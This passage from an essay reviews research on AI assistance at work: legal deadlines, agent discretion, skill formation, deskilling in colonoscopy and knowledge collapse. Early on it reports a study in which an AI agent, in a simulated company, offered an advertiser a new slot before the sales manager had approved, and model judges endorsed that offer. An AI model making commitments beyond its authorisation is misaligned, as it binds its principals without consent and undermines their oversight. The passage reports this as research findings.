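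Such information can be very valuable. Suppose a model gets 95% of deadlines right when it has all the facts, but in 10 of 100 matters it hasn't seen a letter in the file that changes the deadline. If it gets those 10 wrong, it will get 85.5 right on average. A lawyer who supplies the letters raises this to 95, even if she would get only 60 right alone and never overrules the model. She has to recognise that the letters matter, but she doesn't have to judge whether her answer or the model's is right.

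This contribution shrinks if the firm lets an agent search the client's file directly. But an agent with access to information may not act on it. Barres and colleagues placed agents in simulated companies for a working day, with other models playing their coworkers. The 100 tasks were not very technical, but the agent had to work out whose approval it needed, what it could promise and what it should keep private.

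In one task, the agent acted as a television programming director who had to move a local show. The best agent in the test, Astra 6.2 max (Astra 6.2 at its highest reasoning setting), rebuilt the schedule and told the right people. But on two of three attempts it also offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed. It could have learned not to do this from the advertiser's contract, which was in its files. In one of those attempts it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

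Across all the tasks, agents met 92.8% of the technical requirements and 69.7% of those that depended on other people. Within the second group, they met only 61.3% of the requirements involving discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence. When models had more time to reason, their failures to do something required fell by 30%, but their failures to hold back fell by only 10%. A person who knows the organisation might therefore add more by deciding what the agent may send than by checking its calculations.

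Barres and colleagues' evidence that people would do this better is weak. They had professionals do some of the same workdays, about two thirds of them with an AI assistant. The average agent beat the professionals by 26 percentage points on technical requirements and by 21 on interpersonal ones other than discretion. On discretion, the average agent and the professionals were about equal. Astra 6.2 max beat the professionals on every kind of requirement. But the professionals were new to the company and worked against a clock that ran eight times faster than real time. An employee who had dealt with the sales manager for years would have a much better chance of knowing what needed his approval. The researchers also kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, so the results probably understate how well agents do in ordinary work.

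A second model would not easily replace that employee. When Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its day well, without giving them the list of requirements, four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the days that had failed. They approved both days with the unauthorised offer every time they read them, and often called the offer the right thing to do. The models seem to have made the same mistake as the agent about what it was authorised to decide, so their errors were not independent of the agent's.

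Professionals also take responsibility for the result. A client can complain about a lawyer or sue her, and a court can fine her. These risks give her a reason to look for mistakes, but they do not help her recognise them. They might lead her to replace a right answer with a more cautious wrong one, because she would have to defend whichever answer she gave. A firm may need her signature for legal reasons even where her changes make the work slightly worse, but it should not count the signature as an improvement in quality.

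Siu and Fok (2025), in *Augmenting Expert Cognition in the Age of Generative AI*, studied researchers writing survey articles and professionals making sense of business documents. These experts were happy to let AI gather information but preferred to keep control of synthesis and interpretation. That division makes sense when interpretation depends on things only the expert knows, but it doesn't always. In the diagnostic studies, physicians lost points by preferring their own interpretation of facts that the model also had.

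## Do people still learning a job acquire its skills?

A lawyer can catch a model's mistake only if she has learned enough law to recognise it. Junior lawyers have usually learned by doing research and writing first drafts, which a model can now do in minutes. If juniors leave that work to the model, a firm could produce better memos this year but have less capable partners in fifteen years. The firm can't tell from the memos whether this is happening, because their quality depends on both the junior and the model.

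### Performance and learning

Psychologists use "performance" for how well people do while they practise and "learning" for a lasting change in what they can do. Riva and colleagues draw on a 2015 review by Soderstrom and Bjork, which found that conditions that improve performance during practice can weaken later retention, and that conditions that worsen performance can strengthen it. Rereading a statute, for example, is easy and makes it feel familiar, but people usually remember more if they close the book and try to state the rule, even though they do worse at first.

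A model can widen the gap between a learner's performance and her skill, because part of the performance is no longer her own. Suppose a junior lawyer gets 60 of 100 deadlines right alone and has a model that gets 95 right. If she copies its answers, she will score 95 on her first day and 95 a year later. By then her score without the model might have risen to 80, stayed at 60 or fallen, and the firm could not tell which from her work.

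To find out, the firm would have to test her without the model, long enough after she last used it that she isn't just repeating what she read. It would also have to compare her with similar juniors who had practised without a model. If she scores 95 with the model and 75 without it, the 20-point drop measures only the model's contribution to her score. Practising with the model hurt her learning if the other juniors score 85 on the same test, and helped it if they score 70.

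Ke and colleagues (2026), in *AI-induced never-skilling in medical education*, named an outcome that worries firms and medical schools. As Riva and colleagues summarise it, never-skilling is the failure to acquire foundational competences during training, whereas deskilling is the loss of competences people already have. Technology dominance theory made a similar prediction about novices long before chatbots. Ke and colleagues call good assisted work without the underlying competence "false proficiency". Never-skilling is probably harder to notice than deskilling, because the accountants who could no longer do fixed-asset accounting knew they had once been able to, while a junior who has never counted a limitation period has no earlier standard to compare herself with.

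### Practice with answers on demand

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without a chat assistant running GPT-4o. After a 35-minute task, the developers took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored about 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had not. The sample was small, so the true gap could be much narrower or wider. The quiz came straight after the task, so it shows that developers with the assistant learned less in that session, but not whether they would still be behind after using the library for a month.

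In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss among nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chat window had practice grades 48% higher than those of students without AI, but they scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. These are relative changes, so a 17% fall would take a score of 60 to about 50. A third group used a GPT-4 tutor instructed to give teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and this avoided most of the loss. Both versions used the same model, so the difference must have come from how the tutor gave help.

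*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults in total. In the first two, people practised 11 or 12 fraction problems. Half or slightly more had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which the researchers had supplied with every correct solution, so people could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar and gave everyone three more problems to solve unaided. The third experiment followed the same procedure with reading-comprehension questions. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, and they could skip any problem with a click.

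| Test without AI | Solved, after practice with AI | Solved, after practice without AI | Skipped, after practice with AI | Skipped, after practice without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers dropped people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but those with the assistant could pass this check by copying. As a result, 97% of the AI group stayed in the analysis but only 74% of the others did, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. In the second experiment, they replaced this check with a short test given before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

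About half of the shortfall in each experiment came from skipped problems and the rest from wrong answers. The adults who had used GPT-5 had probably practised less than the others and were less willing to make an effort. They are very unlikely to have forgotten fractions in ten minutes, since most had learned them at school. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slow and deprive people of the chance to find out what they can do. They tested neither idea and did not retest anyone later, so the effect might have vanished within an hour. Better models are unlikely to remove the effect, since this assistant already had the right answers.

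In the second experiment, 61% of people with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group, who had never had AI. The remaining 12% said they had not used the assistant, and they solved 89%, 12 points more than the comparison group, although both had practised without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more able or determined people probably left it alone. The same self-selection could explain part of the difference between asking for hints and asking for answers, even though the groups had scored about equally on the three easy problems at the start.

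### Learning that lasted after the help ended

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found gains under conditions much like those of Shen and Tamkin's experiment. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a 500-word essay on it. The researchers randomly allowed about half of the students to use AI, and nearly all of those who used it worked with the GPT-4o account provided. All the students then took a test without help. In an unannounced follow-up a week later, they took another test and wrote another essay, again without help.

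On the first test, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they scored 3.9 points higher than the others' average of 50.0%, and their unaided essays were 0.24 standard deviations better, but both differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students with AI access also broke the rules more often during the first test. Excluding the rule-breakers reduced the gain on that test from 0.28 standard deviations to between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on how the researchers identified them. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the smaller gain a week later is more trustworthy.

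The AI group spent about the same total time on the task, but less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. A research assistant read the chat logs and found that 61% of the users had worked with the model, mostly by asking it to explain concepts. Another 9% had let it do the work, and 27% had done both. Graders rated the first essays of the 9% 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when they had to write on their own, their essays rated 0.14 standard deviations below. This is a case of false proficiency, but it comes from only about six students, who also chose to use the model in this way.

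The fixed 35 minutes probably helped the AI group. At home, a student who finishes an essay in ten minutes may spend the other 25 on something else. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), in which the exam losses from AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but spent as long on their homework as classmates who didn't use it did equally well on the exams.

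Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other randomised experiments in which people learned with AI and then took a test without it. On average, AI raised the unassisted scores by 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). The losses in the better-known experiments are therefore not typical of this research. But many of the experiments used specially designed AI tutors, and nearly all of the learners were students. The results may not apply to people such as junior lawyers, whose main task is to finish work rather than to learn.

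Students can learn at least as much from a well-designed AI tutor as from good teaching. Kestin and colleagues (2025) built a GPT-4 tutor based on active learning, in which students work on problems instead of listening. In a randomised crossover trial, 194 physics undergraduates took one lesson with the tutor and another in an active-learning class. They learned more from the tutor, as measured by a test right after each lesson, and spent less time.

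*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their firm introduced an early language-model assistant in stages. The assistant's developers had trained it on text from the firm's top performers. Lecture notes on the study, also titled *Generative AI at work*, explain that the assistant showed suggested replies and links to technical documents in a separate window, and that agents could copy, edit or ignore a suggestion, or read the documents before replying. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, and the least skilled and experienced resolved 30% more.

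The agents kept part of this gain when the system broke down. An outage is a fairly good test of learning, because agents cannot prepare for it and customers keep writing. However, the firm did not randomly choose who got the assistant first, and speed in customer chats is a narrower skill than legal judgement. The agents also had unusually good conditions for learning, because many times a day they saw an expert's reply to the problem in front of them and had to decide whether to send it.

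The evidence on law students is thinner. Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota discusses his trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, in the interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author commented on a draft, AI did not erode students' reasoning on certain tasks, and the group that used it throughout did better than its comparison group. Schwarcz and his colleagues warn that harm could still appear with longer use. Because that group had AI until the end, the comparison is better evidence about assisted work than about what students learned to do alone.

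### Three months with patent lawyers

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) followed practising patent lawyers for about three months and then tested them without AI. The claims in a patent application define what the patent protects, and lawyers normally need years of supervised practice to write claims that will hold up in court.

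*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary, describes the study's design in detail. The researchers invited 24 law firms that regularly draft patents for Google, and 11 took part. Within each firm, they randomly assigned lawyers with similar experience to an AI group or a control group at a ratio of two to one, which put 90 lawyers in the AI group and 43 in the control group. The AI group used InFlow, an unreleased Google tool that could rewrite a selected passage, insert new text, comment on a draft as an editor or expert would, and look for inconsistencies. The control group kept using its usual legal software. The study ran from May 2025 to February 2026. The tool's models changed during that time, and its default chat model became Gemini 2.5 Pro.

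The lawyers drafted part of a patent from an imaginary inventor's notes after about 10 days, then drafted a harder one after about 90. At the end, they also reviewed a draft the researchers had generated with AI, which contained many errors of substance and style. They had to mark corrections without using AI, as they do when they check a colleague's work for what the trade calls "patent profanity", such as "must" and "essential", which can needlessly narrow a patent's protection. Two lawyers from another firm scored each piece of work without knowing who had used AI.

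| Task | Could the AI group use AI? | Lawyers who finished (control, AI group) | Effect of AI access, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft after 10 days | Yes | 35, 70 | +0.34, with a larger gain for juniors |
| Harder draft after 90 days | Yes | 31, 67 | +0.38, with a larger gain for juniors |
| Review of a flawed draft after 90 days | No | 29, 62 | +0.45 for seniors, no average gain for juniors |

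Seniors were lawyers with at least seven years' experience. In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Autor's conclusion that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". Autor argues that only people who already had basic mental models of the work could build on them with AI.

The conclusion about juniors is based on only 24 people who finished the review, seven of them in the control group. By a rough calculation, a comparison of 17 people with seven has a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations either way. The true effect on juniors could therefore be as large as the effect on seniors, or it could be a substantial loss. The margin for the 67 seniors is about 0.5, so their gain is not certain either. Comparing lawyers within the same firm may make the study's own estimates more precise than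 these rough margins.

Juniors who had worked with AI for three months reviewed the draft about as well, on average, as juniors who had worked without it, so even taken at face value, the result is not evidence of never-skilling. The averages may hide losses, however. *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a Google Research summary by Autor and Rodchenko, reports that the juniors with AI had more strong scores and more weak scores than the others. Some may have learned from the tool while others relied on it. But a split among 17 people could also be chance, and the researchers did not randomly assign different ways of using the tool.

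The study also left open the most obvious question about juniors, which is whether using the tool made them better or worse at drafting claims alone. The tool helped them to draft, but nobody asked the AI group to write claims without it. The unassisted task was to review, and Park reports that the researchers thought this was close to the judgement that seniors normally exercise without AI.

A test at the start as well as the end would have shown how much each lawyer improved. The registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), included reviews of sample drafts in both rounds, but in the study as Park describes it, the lawyers did a review only at the end. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, but one group had only seven juniors, so chance differences in ability could easily remain.

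The seniors' gain may come from getting better at spotting the typical faults of AI-written text more than at patent law in general. They had seen many AI-written passages during three months with an AI drafting tool, and the flawed draft was AI-written too. Spotting these faults is still a useful skill, because future lawyers will review a great deal of AI-written text. A second flawed draft, written by a person, would have separated the two explanations.

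About a third of the lawyers dropped out. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that 91 of 133 completed everything. Similar shares finished the review with AI (69%) and without it (67%), which makes a serious bias from dropout less likely. Lichtenberg reports that Google ran and paid for the study and employed all six of Autor's co-authors. A company that sells AI tools has no obvious reason to want the finding about juniors, but the favourable results deserve a replication by someone else.

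### Why the results differ

Five of these seven studies randomly assigned people to have AI or not, and Kestin and colleagues randomly varied which lesson students took with AI. The customer-support rollout was not random, and neither was the choice between answers and explanations in most of the studies.

| Study | What researchers assigned at random | When people worked without AI | Result without AI |
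|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | AI or none | Right after the task | Loss |
| Bastani and colleagues | Ordinary chat, hints or no AI | Later exam | Loss with ordinary chat, little loss with hints |
| Liu and colleagues | AI or none | Right after practice | Loss |
| Contractor and Reyes | AI allowed or not | Right after the task and a week later | Gain, smaller after a week |
| Kestin and colleagues | AI tutor or class for each lesson | Right after each lesson | Gain compared with the class |
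| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Nothing | During outages | Part of the gain remained |
| Autor and colleagues | AI or none | After about three months of use | Gain for seniors, none on average for juniors |

The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study and the students in Contractor and Reyes's were all new to their subject, used GPT-4o, worked for about 35 minutes and took a test right afterwards. AI hurt the developers but helped the students, so the model, the time spent working and the delay before the test cannot explain the difference.

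The most likely explanation is that AI took over different steps in the two experiments. The developers had to learn to use a library by writing code, and the assistant could write that code for them. The students had to learn facts and mechanisms, mostly by reading. AI took over some of their writing, which left more time to read, and most of those who used it asked it to explain things. The students also earned lottery tickets for right answers on the tests, so they had a reason to learn as well as to finish. The experiments differ in many ways, which weakens the comparison, but the explanation fits the losses in school mathematics, where students practised by solving the problems.

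Contractor and Reyes looked for more direct evidence and found six experiments that randomly steered people towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four of them, steering people away from ready-made answers raised later test scores, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. The largest gain came from a structured sequence of prompts, and the smallest from requiring students to take notes. Bastani and colleagues' hints raised later test scores by 0.18 standard deviations compared with the ordinary chat window. In the fifth experiment, students learned no more from a specially designed tutor than from ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores, although similar advice had worked in one of the first four. Tutor design seems to matter, but a tutor that withholds answers does not necessarily improve learning.

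Learners should keep the steps that exercise the skills they need. The junior lawyer loses little if a model formats her citations, but if it counts the months to every deadline, she misses the practice that would teach her what starts, stops and restarts a limitation period. She could instead ask the model which events restart the period and why, then look for them in the file and count the months herself. This takes longer, and beginners may not do it unprompted. Ma and colleagues observed that novices pasted, delegated and reviewed superficially more often than experts did.

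Prior knowledge probably helps most when people must learn by judging the model's work. A senior patent lawyer can work out what is wrong with a poor claim and learn from doing so, while a junior may notice only that it reads well. But beginners can learn from AI too. Contractor and Reyes's students did so despite starting with almost no knowledge of their topics, and in Cruces and colleagues' Argentine experiment, the less educated adults kept some of their gains on a later task without AI. Understanding an explanation of unfamiliar facts may require less background than criticizing a draft.

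A test given right after people lose access to AI may exaggerate a loss of skill, because they are still adjusting to working without help, or exaggerate a gain, because they remember what they have just read. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the advantage fell by nearly half in a week, though the fall could be due to chance. Autor and colleagues tested lawyers after three months in which they could use the tool right up to the test. Their study therefore covers long exposure but provides little evidence about how much people remember after months without AI.

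Juniors also learn from colleagues, and AI may change that without affecting test results for a while. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most junior software developers thought they learned less deeply with AI than by reading, research and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked seniors how to implement something or which library to use. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and the overall design. Seniors may be glad to answer fewer routine questions and could spend the time teaching judgement, but they often discover through such questions that a junior has misunderstood something more basic.

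Some firms now train people directly to review AI's work. In *How AI Changes the Apprenticeship Path*, a patent law firm describes giving trainees AI-generated documents with deliberate flaws, along with the source materials, and asking them to find the flaws. Trainees therefore practise reviewing, which suits lawyers who will spend much of their careers doing it. The firm has published no results, and the exercise may not work for trainees who have never drafted a patent claim themselves. The firm could test this by randomly choosing half of a year's trainees to draft without AI for their first few months, then giving all the trainees the same flawed document a year later.

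## Do experienced workers lose skills?

The partner who supervises the junior lawyer calculated limitation periods for twenty years before she had a model, so she is not at risk of never-skilling, but she could still lose the skill by no longer using it. To find out whether experienced people lose skills this way, researchers have to measure how well they work without the tool, both before and after they start using it. The best-known study of this kind concerns colonoscopy. The tool was an image detector that marks possible polyps on the live video of the bowel, not a generative model.

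### Fewer adenomas found in Poland

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate before and after four Polish centres began using an AI detector in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. Once the detector arrived, it switched on automatically on some days and was off on others. The researchers skipped the first 100 examinations at each centre and compared only those done without the detector.

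Detection fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) in the three months before to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination stayed the same.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the detector caused the fall. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger and more often men, and may have differed in ways nobody recorded. The Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that it was unclear whether all the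 later patients had been randomly assigned to an examination without the detector.

Part of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate fell by 12.1 percentage points at the centre where it started highest, at 39.7%. The five female endoscopists' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a smaller drop that could be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the women account for about two thirds of the total fall.

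The detection rate was also unexpectedly low when the detector was switched on. Randomised trials had found that such detectors raise the rate by about 8 percentage points, so endoscopists with unchanged skills should have reached about 36% with it. They reached 25.3%, which was lower than their rate before the detector was introduced. They may have become less careful whether or not the detector was on, with the detector only partly making up for it. But a change in the patients could also have lowered the rates both with and without the detector.

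Even if the detector was responsible, the endoscopists are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what they had practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated and focused when working without it. Budzyń's team described its study as a source of hypotheses and called for trials to test them, in a reply printed beneath van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues' letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025).

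### Later studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without a detector, then with one, and then without it again. The study counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

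| Endoscopists | Before the detector | Later, without it | When the later examinations took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | On days between days with the detector |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | After the detector had gone |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | After the detector had gone |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. For the experienced group, the confidence interval included a fall to about 23%, so the study does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the detector is gone. Their experienced endoscopists also found no more polyps with the detector (26.7%) than without it, so they may never have relied on it, and their skills would then have had little reason to decline.

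*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) found no decline in unassisted detection over three years among 4,712 matched patients at a single centre in Japan. Endoscopists who already found many adenomas even improved. However, the study was observational, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the result, points out that the research team included developers of the detector.

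*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, reports that endoscopists found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without the detector, perhaps because it drew their attention to trivial growths. If so, the detector made assisted work worse, which is a separate problem from losing skill. Together, the three studies make a lasting loss of skill look less likely than the Polish result did alone.

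### Measured loss and reported fear

Tests of experienced people who use generative models have been more encouraging. In the patent-lawyer experiment, senior lawyers reviewed a flawed draft better after three months with AI. In another study, customer-support agents kept part of their gains during AI outages. But neither study tested whether experts can still do a task they have handed over completely. Riva and colleagues report that most of the evidence on generative AI and human skills covers minutes to weeks, far too short to show what happens over a career.

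*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in a US survey worried about losing skills through overreliance on AI. This shows that the worry is common, but the survey did not test respondents' skills. The article also presents Shen and Tamkin's experiment as evidence that AI degrades software engineers' abilities, but that experiment measured how much developers learned about something new, not whether they lost a skill they already had. Managers' opinions can't replace a test either, because managers normally see only work done with AI.

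### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how a good machine can leave people badly prepared for its failures. She was writing mainly about the operators of industrial plants, and her argument has four premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. They leave people the rest, along with the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
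2. People therefore take over when something unusual has happened, so the cases they face are harder than average.
3. Skills and knowledge fade without use.
4. The routine cases that the machine now handles used to provide the practice.

She concluded that operators have the least practice when they need the most skill. The most reliable machines may therefore require the most spending on training, because their operators rarely take over.

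Suppose the partner used to work out 200 deadlines a year, ten of them hard. If a model takes over the 190 routine ones, she loses 95% of her practice, and the ten she still works out are all hard. If a better model then takes over eight of those, she works out only two a year.

The first premise fits generative models least well. A current model may solve a difficult legal problem and then fail to act on a letter in the client's file, so the cases it leaves to people are not always the ones a lawyer would find hard. The second premise holds, but matters less when there is time to recover. A plant operator may have minutes to act, while a lawyer can usually spend an afternoon looking up a rule she has half forgotten. An endoscopist is more like the plant operator, because she cannot go back for a polyp she did not notice.

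The third premise is surely true in the long run. Some accountants, for example, could no longer do fixed-asset accounting. But they had relied on their program for many years, so we can't tell from their case how quickly a skill fades. The fourth premise depends on how the partner uses the model. If she reads the memo closely and corrects it, she still practises legal judgement, though she gets less practice at building an argument from nothing, whereas forwarding it unread gives her practice at neither.

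### When a tool levels skill and when it multiplies it

Crowston and Bolici, in *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*, try to predict a tool's effect from the steps it leaves to its user, such as writing the prompt, judging the result and editing it. They expect a levelling effect when the prompt comes ready-made and the output is easy to judge and needs little editing, because experts then cannot use their expertise. They expect a multiplier effect, which widens the gap between experts and novices, when users must do more of these steps.

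Two experiments they review illustrate the difference. Campero and colleagues (2022) asked people to reproduce a web page using GPT-3 to write the code. Of 50 people who could not program, 95% finished, in about the same time as professional programmers. Jia and colleagues (2024) studied 40 sales agents. For half of them, an AI telephone system made the first calls and passed on only interested customers. Among these agents, the best were 2.8 times as likely to make a sale as the weakest, because their remaining work was to answer unexpected questions and persuade people.

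Crowston and Bolici's rule fits other studies less well. The Boston consultants wrote their own prompts and had to judge the output, so under the rule the strongest should have gained most, but the weakest did. Crowston and Bolici present the rule as speculation, and it probably also requires that novices do the steps left to the user noticeably worse than experts do.

Crowston and Bolici also use "deskilling" to mean that a job requires less skill, which can happen without any worker losing skill. The studies they review compared people's assisted work, so those studies cannot show that experts became less skilled. But levelling does give experts less reason to stay skilled. If a novice with a model earns the firm as much as a partner does, the firm has less reason to pay for the partner's expertise.

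### How accurate advice could erode shared knowledge

When many people make less effort to learn, others may be worse off too. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how limitation periods work, and knowledge of the particular case. A lawyer who studies a case learns about both, and a little of what she learns reaches other lawyers through articles, court decisions and conversation. She does all the work but gets almost none of the benefit to others. When AI gives her accurate advice about her case, she studies less and passes on less.

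A simplified version fits into one equation, similar to one in Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*:

next year's knowledge = (1 − d) × this year's knowledge + new contributions

Suppose a profession has 100 units of shared knowledge. Each year, 10% of it goes out of date and members contribute 10 new units, so the stock stays at 100. If AI reduces contributions to 4 units a year, the stock gradually shrinks to 40, where the 10% lost each year equals the 4 units added.

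The decline can also reinforce itself, because general knowledge makes it more worthwhile to study a particular case, so people study less as that knowledge shrinks. If contributions equal 4% of the remaining stock, the stock shrinks by 6% a year, halving in about 11 years and eventually approaching zero. Acemoglu and colleagues call this outcome "knowledge collapse". In their model, it becomes unavoidable if the advice is accurate enough and people respond by sharply cutting their effort. Moderately accurate AI can therefore leave society better off than very accurate AI.

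Four assumptions do most of the work:

- **Case-specific advice is worthless without general knowledge.** This suits an adviser that supplies facts to a person who decides. It suits an agent less well, because an agent can combine both kinds of knowledge and hand over a finished memo.
- **AI adds no general knowledge.** Kallel and El Louadi object that AI already does, for example by predicting protein structures. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension, where AI-generated data keeps the stock above zero but does not fully replace human effort.
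- **People cut their effort sharply.** Nobody has measured how sharply. Kallel and El Louadi expect doctors and lawyers to cut it less than others, because licensing, liability and reputation give them reasons to keep learning.
- **Each generation is identical and works only once.** Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that this leaves out older people who pass on what they know.

The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. A study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, cited by Kallel and El Louadi, found that activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. According to Catrinescu's *The Capability Transfer* (2026), new questions fell from more than 200,000 a month at the 2014 peak to about 1,400 in July 2026. But the decline began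 before ChatGPT, and some of the discussion may have moved to private chats and company documents.

Kallel and El Louadi point out a more distinctive prediction of the theory, that AI advice itself should eventually get worse as the shared knowledge behind it shrinks. So far, though, models have become far better at writing code while the forum emptied, which suggests that their developers found other sources of knowledge. The theory describes a possible danger but is a weak basis for a forecast.

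It is an even weaker basis for the remedy in the Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), which proposes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. A cap would certainly harm everyone who needs good advice, to prevent a loss that depends on an unmeasured response. Better sharing of what people learn is much easier to defend, because it raises welfare in the model at any level of AI accuracy.

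### Does it matter if a skill fades?

People have given up many skills without regret. Most drivers with satellite navigation read maps less well than they once did, but they still reach their destinations. Van de Sande and colleagues argue similarly that when a detector takes over part of the search for growths in endoscopy, doctors may give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the detector is missing or wrong.

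Those two situations can cause very different amounts of harm. Suppose the partner's firm handles 1,000 deadlines a year with a model that is right 95% of the time, and the model is unavailable for ten of them. Suppose also that without practice, her own accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, and she catches 20% of the model's errors instead of 60%.

| What the lost skill costs | Calculation | Extra wrong deadlines a year |
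|---|---|---|
| During outages | 10 × (80% − 60%) | 2 |
| When the model is wrong | 990 × 5% × (60% − 20%) | about 20 |

An outage is therefore a poor reason to keep everyone in practice, especially since the firm could often wait for the model to come back. Most of the damage comes from errors she no longer catches while the model is working normally. That damage shrinks as models improve. If the model were 99.5% accurate, she would miss only about two more errors a year because of the lost skill, and the firm might reasonably let the skill fade unless those errors were very expensive.

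The firm may also have to replace the model, as the accounting firm replaced its program. The supplier might raise its prices, for example, or withdraw the model. The firm would then need people who can judge the new model's memos, but a few experts could do that for the whole firm. The case for keeping skills is therefore strong only for some people and some skills.

### Which skills to practise

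A skill is worth deliberate practice if it takes a long time to regain and people need it either to catch serious errors or when they have no time to look things up. Knowing which events restart a limitation period meets this test, because a lawyer who has forgotten that such events exist will not look for the supplier's letter. Formatting citations does not meet it, but searching the bowel wall by eye clearly does, as long as detectors still miss growths that a careful doctor would find.

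Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. These proposals are sensible but untested. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

Switching off a useful tool can also harm the patient or client who is served without it. A lawyer can avoid this by working out the deadline herself before she opens the memo. The partner handles 200 deadlines a year, so doing this for one in 20, at 15 minutes each, would take her two and a half hours a year. Ten attempts may be too few to maintain the skill, but she could choose the hard ones, and the firm would learn how accurate she is without the tool.

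Some organisations already keep the records that would reveal a decline in skill. Zhou's endoscopy unit at Stanford tracks each doctor's detection rate and inspection time, and helps those with low rates to improve. The unit also tested a detector for three months, found no significant gain in the detection rate (40.1% with it and 41.8% without) and did not keep it.

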